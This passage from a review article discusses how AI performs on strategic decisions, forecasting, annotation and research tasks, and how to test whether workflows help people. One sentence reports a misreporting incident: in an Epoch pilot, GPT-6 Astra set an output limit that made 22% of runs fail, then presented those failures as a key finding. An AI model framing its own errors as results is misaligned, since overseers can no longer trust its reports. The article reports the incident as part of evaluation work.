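The paper's main positive finding concerns 184 people with at least ten years as managers. With the agents, the quality of their plans rose by 0.42 points more than it did for experienced managers working alone (interval 0.01 to 0.83). With ordinary chat, the figure was 0.20 (−0.22 to 0.63). The intervals overlap too much to show that the agents were better than chat, even for this group. The p-value for the agents' effect was 0.046, and the researchers looked at several subgroups and eight outcomes, so the result could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the less experienced managers must have done roughly 0.14 points worse with the agents than alone, because the average effect across all managers was about zero.

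Experienced managers' confidence in their theories rose by 0.39 points more with the agents than without AI (p = 0.012), although the abstract says that these managers improved "without confidence inflation". Better plans may have justified some of that rise, but it was larger than the rise for managers as a whole.

Among the 113 managers with doctorates, the agents raised the managers' own estimates of success by 8.4 points (3.9 to 13.0) with no clear gain in quality. Of those with the agents, 64% sent only one message, compared with 34% of those with ordinary chat. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that these managers handed over the task and trusted an answer written in familiar academic language. Each AI group had only 36 people, so this explanation is a hypothesis to test in a larger experiment.

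### Picking the better of two startups

A plan that experts like can still fail, so *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis and colleagues, 2026) measured strategic foresight, the ability to predict how strategic choices will turn out. The 348 participants had all held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. They watched pitch videos for two real startups, one selling a water filter bottle and the other a charging and storage device for power sockets. They then listed the pros and cons of each and chose the one they expected to be more successful. The bottle company had raised its money, delivered on time and gone on to sell through ordinary shops, while the other had failed at all three.

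The experiment varied time, limiting some participants to three minutes per startup, and access to a GPT-4o chatbot that had transcripts of the videos. The table shows how many people in each group picked the bottle.

| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62.1% of 87 | 65.9% of 85 |
| Three minutes per startup | 54.3% of 105 | 64.8% of 71 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the rows gives 57.8% without the chatbot and 65.4% with it, a gain of 7.6 points with an interval of about −3 to 18. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the chatbot helped, but a useful benefit remains possible.

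The chatbot did change how people thought about the startups. Without a time limit, people who used it made lists covering 9.4 categories on average, such as costs or market size, compared with 4.1 for people without it. Chatbot users gave fewer points in each category, felt more overloaded, and felt less ownership of their lists. The researchers had told the chatbot to use only information from the videos, so it could help people notice things but couldn't add evidence, such as how similar products had sold.

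In the Aristotle experiment, experts judged whether a person's written plan had improved, while Kanis and colleagues checked whether a person's choice matched what had happened. A chatbot could easily make a plan look better to experts without affecting the accuracy of a person's choice. Accuracy is the more objective measure, but everyone judged the same pair of startups, so someone who preferred water bottles to chargers would have scored as well as someone with real insight. The experiment would need many more pairs to measure foresight in general.

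### A tournament with 30 ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, used 30 ventures instead of two and had models make the predictions themselves. The ventures were American technology projects raising money on Kickstarter, where the public funds new products in advance. They launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered the predictions in autumn 2025, while fundraising was still open. This timing kept later information from leaking into the predictions, a problem in many forecasting tests.

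GPT-5 turned each campaign page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words, leaving out the money raised so far. Each of 19 models then predicted which project in every pair would raise more. The models judged each pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons per model, and each model's ranking ordered the projects by number of wins.

Two groups of people worked from the same summaries. In the first, 346 managers recruited online made three comparisons each, which the researchers combined into a single ranking. In the second, three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. The last column shows the money raised by a forecaster's top five picks as a share of the money raised by the actual top five.

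| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

The best model clearly ranked the ventures better than the managers did (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). The paper's introduction and discussion also understate that investor's accuracy, giving the share of correctly ordered pairs as about 60%. The results section gives 67%, which fits the correlation of 0.45 much better.

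Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the best of 19 models, identified only after the outcomes were known, so some of its lead may be luck. In a second set of 26 projects, without human forecasters, the models scored somewhat lower. The strongest models stayed near the top, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.54. A firm that picks the winner of one tournament can expect it to do less well in the next.

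The managers ranked the ventures poorly overall, but the five they ranked highest raised most of the money, as did the top five of many models. The funds raised ranged from $10 to almost $482,000, and the five most successful projects raised about 88% of the total. Someone who could back only five ventures would have done far better by following the managers than by following the best investor. However, a single project raised more than a third of all the money, so one lucky pick makes a large difference.

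Combining people with models didn't help. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.67. Similarly, adding weaker bots to a team lowered the team's score in the Metaculus tournaments. Csaszar and colleagues tested only combinations of finished rankings, so a person and a model working through the evidence together might do better.

### What ranking ventures leaves out

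A Kickstarter campaign measures whether the public will pay for a product in advance, not whether the company will deliver it, make a profit or survive a new competitor. The forecasters also had no influence over the outcome, whereas a manager who buys another company has to predict how well the two firms will work together and then get them to do so.

The tournament also started after much of the strategic work had been done. The entrepreneurs had found a problem, designed a product and chosen how to sell it, and GPT-5 had selected which facts about each venture the forecasters would see. A good strategist might reject all 30 ventures and propose another, but the scoring gave no credit for that. The result is strong evidence that models can help sort a long list of similar proposals, but much weaker evidence that they can decide what a company should do.

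### When the wording changes the grade

Strategy researchers also use language models to label plans, pitches and company reports, then treat the labels as data. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, tested how stable these labels are. They repeatedly asked language models to choose between the same two business models, changing one feature of the request at a time. The results shifted by 12 to 85 percentage points, depending on the feature changed.

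| What changed | Largest shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judging as an environmental activist instead of the founder | 85 |
| Judging as the founder instead of an investor | 16 |
| Rephrasing the question without changing its meaning | 28 |
| Asking which plan is better written, not which is likelier to succeed | 13 |
| Adding that Elon Musk, not an unknown person, backs a plan | 13 |

The 85-point shift is the least worrying of these, because an environmental activist and a founder might well favour different businesses, so the model may have been following its instructions. The same is true of the question about writing quality. The 28-point shift is a problem because all the versions were supposed to mean the same thing. Some other rephrasings, however, moved the result by only about 3 points.

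The choice of language model mattered even more. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose B 85% of the time. Across six language models, agreement was barely better than chance. These are older language models, and the tests used a single pair of business models. If the two business models were almost equally good, small changes would change the choice more easily than if one were clearly better.

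Unstable labels can create false findings as well as noise. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether famous investors back better companies, and the model gives higher grades to any plan with a famous backer. The researcher would then conclude that famous investors choose better companies even if they don't, and a larger sample would increase confidence in that conclusion without correcting the bias.

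Camuffo and colleagues propose treating the model like a human coder whose reliability needs measuring. The researcher writes a rubric with concrete examples for each grade, removes names that shouldn't affect the grade, and randomises the order of the options. For a simple label, they recommend asking the question in three to five wordings and collecting 20 answers to each from each of two model families, which takes 120 to 200 calls per text. The researcher then combines the answers by a rule fixed in advance, reports how far the models agreed, and compares a sample with human judgments.

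This procedure should reduce the influence of any one wording, and it shows readers how much the labels vary. It can't remove a bias that all the models share, which is why the comparison with people matters. The venture tournament used a single standard prompt, so some of the differences between models could come from how they reacted to it. Each model did compare the projects in both orders, which guards against a preference for the first option.

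### Competing hypotheses in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts often have to explain events when some evidence is missing or deliberately misleading. Analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, is meant to stop them from settling on the first plausible explanation. The analyst lists several explanations and the evidence, then judges how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, taking one piece at a time. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

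Suppose a country's president starts praising a rival bloc. An analyst might fill in a table like this:

| Evidence | It is changing sides | It wants better terms from its allies | It is appealing to voters at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president praises the bloc in a speech | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The country renews a long arms contract with its allies | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| It privately offers its allies to stop the speeches in return for aid | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |

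The speech attracts the most attention, but it fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The private offer is much more informative. The analyst would tentatively conclude that the country wants better terms, then ask which evidence this conclusion depends on and what future events would overturn it.

In a scaffolded workflow, one model call could propose explanations, another could gather evidence, further calls could fill in the cells, and ordinary code could count the contradictions. An explanation that the first call missed would never enter the table. The workflow could also count ten news stories based on one false report as ten pieces of evidence. With 20 pieces of evidence and three explanations, it would need 60 judgments, and the annotation experiments show how much a model's judgment can depend on the wording of the question.

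Rousek (2026), in *Engineering Governable Agentic Workflows with Large Language Models for Defence Decision Support*, proposes a related workflow. A planner splits the request into smaller questions, and a retriever collects evidence and records its source. A verifier then marks each claim as supported, contested or unsupported before a synthesizer writes the report and a reviewer checks it. A human analyst has to approve the scope at the start and the report at the end. In a case like the one above, the verifier would accept that the president made a friendly statement but mark the claim of a formal policy change as contested if no policy document confirmed it.

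This borrows some habits from structured analysis, such as testing evidence before writing the conclusion, but it doesn't compare explanations in a table. That comparison matters because a well-supported claim can fit every explanation, as the speech does. The verifier would correctly approve the claim that the president gave the speech, but the report could still infer too much from it.

Rousek proposes the workflow but has not tested whether it produces more accurate assessments. He suggests comparing workflows with and without its controls, measuring both the quality of the output and the completeness of the records. The records could help a reviewer find where an error began, but complete records don't guarantee a correct conclusion.

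### The dispute over whether models can do strategy

Sceptics argue that the best strategies depend on ideas that most people believe are wrong, and that models are poorly suited to finding them. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) attributes this weakness to how models produce text. They learn frequent patterns more strongly than rare ones in training, and they write by choosing from the most probable continuations, so unusual combinations of ideas seldom appear. By this account, models are excellent at summarising what is widely known about an industry, but poorly suited to producing an idea that a company's competitors haven't had. McBride concludes that models cannot make scientific or strategic breakthroughs.

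The DeepMind agents' proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is strong evidence against the part of that conclusion about science. A system that tends towards common ideas can evidently still find a rare one if it can make many attempts and recognise which one works. Strategy has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks proofs. A model could write 300 unusual business plans, but someone would still have to choose among them, and that is difficult because the best plan may look foolish until it succeeds.

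Csaszar and colleagues argue that the language models in their tournament did more than repeat familiar text, since the ventures were new and the outcomes hadn't yet happened. A sceptic can reply that a new gadget resembles many older ones, so past patterns are a good guide to its sales. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their task may not have required the kind of theory-building that sceptics have in mind. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much of strategy the tournament represents than about its result.

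*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), which introduces a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, clarifies this disagreement by dividing strategic questions into four levels. The simplest questions are about what will happen if present trends continue. The next are about what a familiar action would do, and the third about what an untried action would do. The hardest are about what new kind of business would make a desired future possible. The venture tournament is closest to the first level, which is the easiest to score and has produced the clearest evidence for models so far. The managers' food waste task was nearer the fourth, but it could be graded only by opinion.

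The essay also collects the views of several researchers. Teppo Felin argues that models can't do strategy because they recombine material from the past, while strategists reason about causes to create something that doesn't exist yet. Jessica Hullman doubts that models can frame a problem when goals and values are unclear and competitors may react. Felipe Csaszar, who led the tournament, thinks that the main obstacle is verification and that models could learn from scores if there were reliable ways to score strategic decisions. James Evans would use AI to bring out disagreement within a company rather than to produce a single recommendation.

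Companies may hand over decisions before this dispute is settled. The essay argues that they will do so where they can score results often, limit the damage from mistakes, state clearly what they want, and hold someone responsible. Daily price changes meet these conditions fairly well, because a firm can cap each change and see the effect on sales within days. A merger meets almost none of them, because the firm makes it once, can't easily undo it and may argue for years about whether it worked. Even with prices, a system that maximises this month's revenue could drive away loyal customers while looking successful in the monthly figures.

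## How to test whether a workflow beats people working without it

A company that wants to hand a decision to a workflow needs to know how well its own staff make that decision. The unaided baseline is how well comparable people perform without the workflow, and the uplift is any improvement when they use it. Measuring uplift alone can mislead, because people might have improved just as much with an ordinary chatbot, or the workflow might have done better without them.

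### Four conditions

In this invented example, a consultancy tests a workflow that writes market assessments. Experts who don't know how each assessment was written decide whether a client could use it. The figures are true rates, so chance doesn't affect them.

| Condition | Usable assessments |
|---|---|
| People alone | 50% |
| People with plain chat | 66% |
| People with the workflow | 64% |
| The workflow alone | 72% |

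If the consultancy left plain chat out of its test, it would credit the workflow with a gain of 14 percentage points. Plain chat with the same model gives a gain of 16 points, so the workflow's extra stages and checkers don't help the staff. The managers' experiment found a similar pattern, and comparing the three agents only with managers working alone would not have shown how much better plain chat did.

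If the consultancy didn't test the workflow alone, it would miss that the staff make the output worse. If it tested only the workflow alone and people alone, it would see a 22-point gap and might expect staff to gain that much by adopting the workflow, when they gain 14. Without testing people working unaided, it couldn't tell whether any of the tools helped.

A fifth condition, a single model call with no person involved, takes almost no extra work to add. It shows whether the scaffold does better than the same model alone, which the maths pipelines usually failed to do.

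### Accepting wrong output and overruling right output

The staff in the example could have lowered the workflow's score from 72% to 64% by repairing 6 of every 28 bad assessments and spoiling 14 of every 72 good ones. If a workflow is right with probability *w*, and a person repairs a share *c* of its wrong outputs and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, the combined accuracy is

*w*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *w*)*c*

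A reviewer improves the results only if *c*/*s* is greater than *w*/(1 − *w*), where *c* is the rate at which they correct wrong outputs, *s* is the rate at which they spoil right ones, and *w* is the workflow's accuracy. The ratio *c*/*s* must exceed about 2.6 if the workflow is right 72% of the time, and 19 if it is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who improves a workflow's results could therefore make them worse once the workflow becomes more accurate.

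*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. It tended to beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and to fall short when the AI outperformed people. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of the AI systems were much weaker than current models, and many only classified things.

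Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave management consultants a business case on which GPT-4 tended to give a plausible wrong answer. About 84% of the consultants working without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) asked almost 1,300 members of the British public to work out what was wrong in written medical cases. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than people without them. Some participants left out symptoms the model needed, and others didn't use a correct suggestion it gave them.

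More scepticism would have helped the consultants but might have made the patients' results worse. A company can find out whether its staff are too sceptical of a workflow or not sceptical enough by saving the output before anyone edits it, then grading the unedited and edited versions.

### Random assignment and the feeling of speed

If staff choose whether to use the workflow, the most capable people might choose it and make it look more effective than it is. Researchers can prevent this by randomly assigning each person to work with or without it. They can also randomize by task, so that each person does some tasks with the workflow and some without, and differences between people cancel out.

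METR, a non-profit research institute that evaluates AI models, ran its first trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026). Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

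The developers didn't notice that the AI tools were slowing them down, according to *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026). They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, which used newer tools and included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table combines the estimates METR (2026) published for both trials.

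| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

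Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves one hour on seven of them and six hours on the other three. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

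METR thinks AI probably speeds these developers up now, and described the acceleration as "material" in its February 2026 progress report. But its trial gives very little evidence of the size of the effect. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also do that, but more people would refuse, and detecting the same effect would require more developers.

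A simpler method is to survey people about how much time they save, but a survey can't show whether their estimates are accurate. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report that 637 American and British scientists estimated saving nearly seven hours a week on average. That is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, and METR's first group of developers misjudged their own speed by far more than that. The scientists used newer tools for different work, so their estimates may well be right.

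Saving time at one stage also doesn't necessarily produce more finished research. In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

### Grading the work and counting the checking

A difference in speed means little if quality also changes, and some of METR's developers said the quality of their work did. Epoch AI measured quality by testing models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, about the same context as a new employee, and one attempt with no human help.

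The graders used the standards Epoch applies to its staff, and a score of 100% would mean that the company could safely automate the task. In the October round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this still counts as failing the task, because a manager would have sent back every one of these outputs. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

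In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard either. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also rated their own output above better human work, which is a strong reason to have people grade the work.

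Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. That makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but it lowers the average score, so the results understate how much of Epoch's work models can already handle.

The Remote Labor Index measures what share of outputs are usable as they stand, which an average score doesn't show. People compare an agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's work was at least as good in 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index began. The newer models also had a stronger scaffold, so the improvement can't be attributed to the models or the scaffold alone.

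The value of a success rate like this depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose an analyst at the consultancy needs ten hours to write an assessment and three to check a draft, and rewrites every rejected draft from scratch. If a share *q* of the drafts is usable, the average time is

3 + 10(1 − *q*) hours

If 72% of the draft is usable, the work takes 5.8 hours. If only 15.8% is usable, it takes 11.4 hours, and the analyst would be quicker without the workflow. The workflow saves time only when more than 30% is usable. These figures assume that the analyst's checks are perfect. A test that stops the clock when the draft arrives would leave out all the time the analyst then spends on it.

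Graders should not know which condition produced the work. Putting all the work in a common template helps, because formatting often reveals that a model wrote it. Even then, experts disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers chose the better of two AI safety research proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The estimated agreement between people was 77% when only strongly held judgments were kept. Experts grading a consultancy's work would probably agree less often, because a consultancy can't drop the clients whose assessments are hard to grade.

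### Equal budgets and strong opponents

The people in a test should be as good as those who would otherwise do the job. The graduates who screened papers for the otto-SR study missed far more than experienced review teams usually do, which made the workflow look better. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set a higher standard in *TasteVal*. They recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, paid them to read up on the field first, and counted only the best human attempt on each task.

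TasteVal measures how well a researcher chooses experiments and interprets the results. Its eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, come from AI development. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code for everyone. Each participant had five days and 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI.

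The main measure is a multiplier: the computing time the best expert needs to reach a certain score, divided by the computing time the model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it very probably chose its experiments more efficiently than the best experts did.

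The budgets were equal in computing time but not in money. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123, mostly salary. A company could run the model 32 times for the price of one expert attempt, so a comparison at equal cost would favour the model even more.

The test also favours the model because every task came with a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and no expert attempted the hidden version. In the records Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to luck.

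TasteVal also gives everyone the problem to work on, so it doesn't test how well they choose one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

TasteVal tests only two of the four conditions, people alone and the model alone, though both used the same coding agent. The experts couldn't use AI to help design experiments or interpret results, so the study can't show whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would beat Opus 5.5 by itself.

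It does test what the scaffold adds. When Opus 4.8 did the whole job as a single agent, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate coding agent, and the single agent cost about half as much. In another version, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no gain.

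### Outcomes fixed in advance and enough tasks

Two reasonable measures of the same runs can give very different results. The best models on TasteVal have doubled their efficiency every 3.0 months since December 2025 when measured by computing time, but only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up, when measured by the quality of the final result. Before the test begins, researchers should name the main outcome and any subgroups they plan to examine, because otherwise they can pick whichever measure gives the more exciting result.

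They should also calculate how many tasks they need. If the true success rates in two conditions are *p* and *q*, the number of independent tasks needed in each is roughly

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the invented consultancy:

| Comparison | True rates | Assessments needed in each condition |
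|---|---|---|
| People alone and people with the workflow | 50% and 64% | 192 |
| People with the workflow and the workflow alone | 64% and 72% | 530 |
| People with the workflow and people with chat | 64% and 66% | About 8,900 |

Few companies could afford to run the last comparison. They don't need to, because a much smaller test can show that any advantage the workflow has over chat is too small to justify building it.

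Several assessments by one person provide less information than the same number by different people. If each analyst writes five, and the quality of assessments by the same analyst has a correlation of 0.3, the number needed rises from 192 to about 420. Using the same assignments in every condition reduces the number needed, because a hard client then lowers scores in all of them. If the two versions of an assignment got different verdicts 34% of the time, about 134 assignments would be enough, though different people would have to write the two versions.

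Repeating the same few tasks helps much less. On TasteVal, a model's multiplier often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude, and this caused most of the uncertainty in the averages. If results vary as much between tasks as between runs, the variance of an average over *T* tasks with *n* runs each is proportional to

1/*T* + 1/(*Tn*)

In a test with eight tasks and six runs of each, doubling the runs lowers the variance by only 7%, while doubling the tasks halves it. Even with 99 questions, Metaculus could not tell whether its professional forecasters were still slightly better than the bots.
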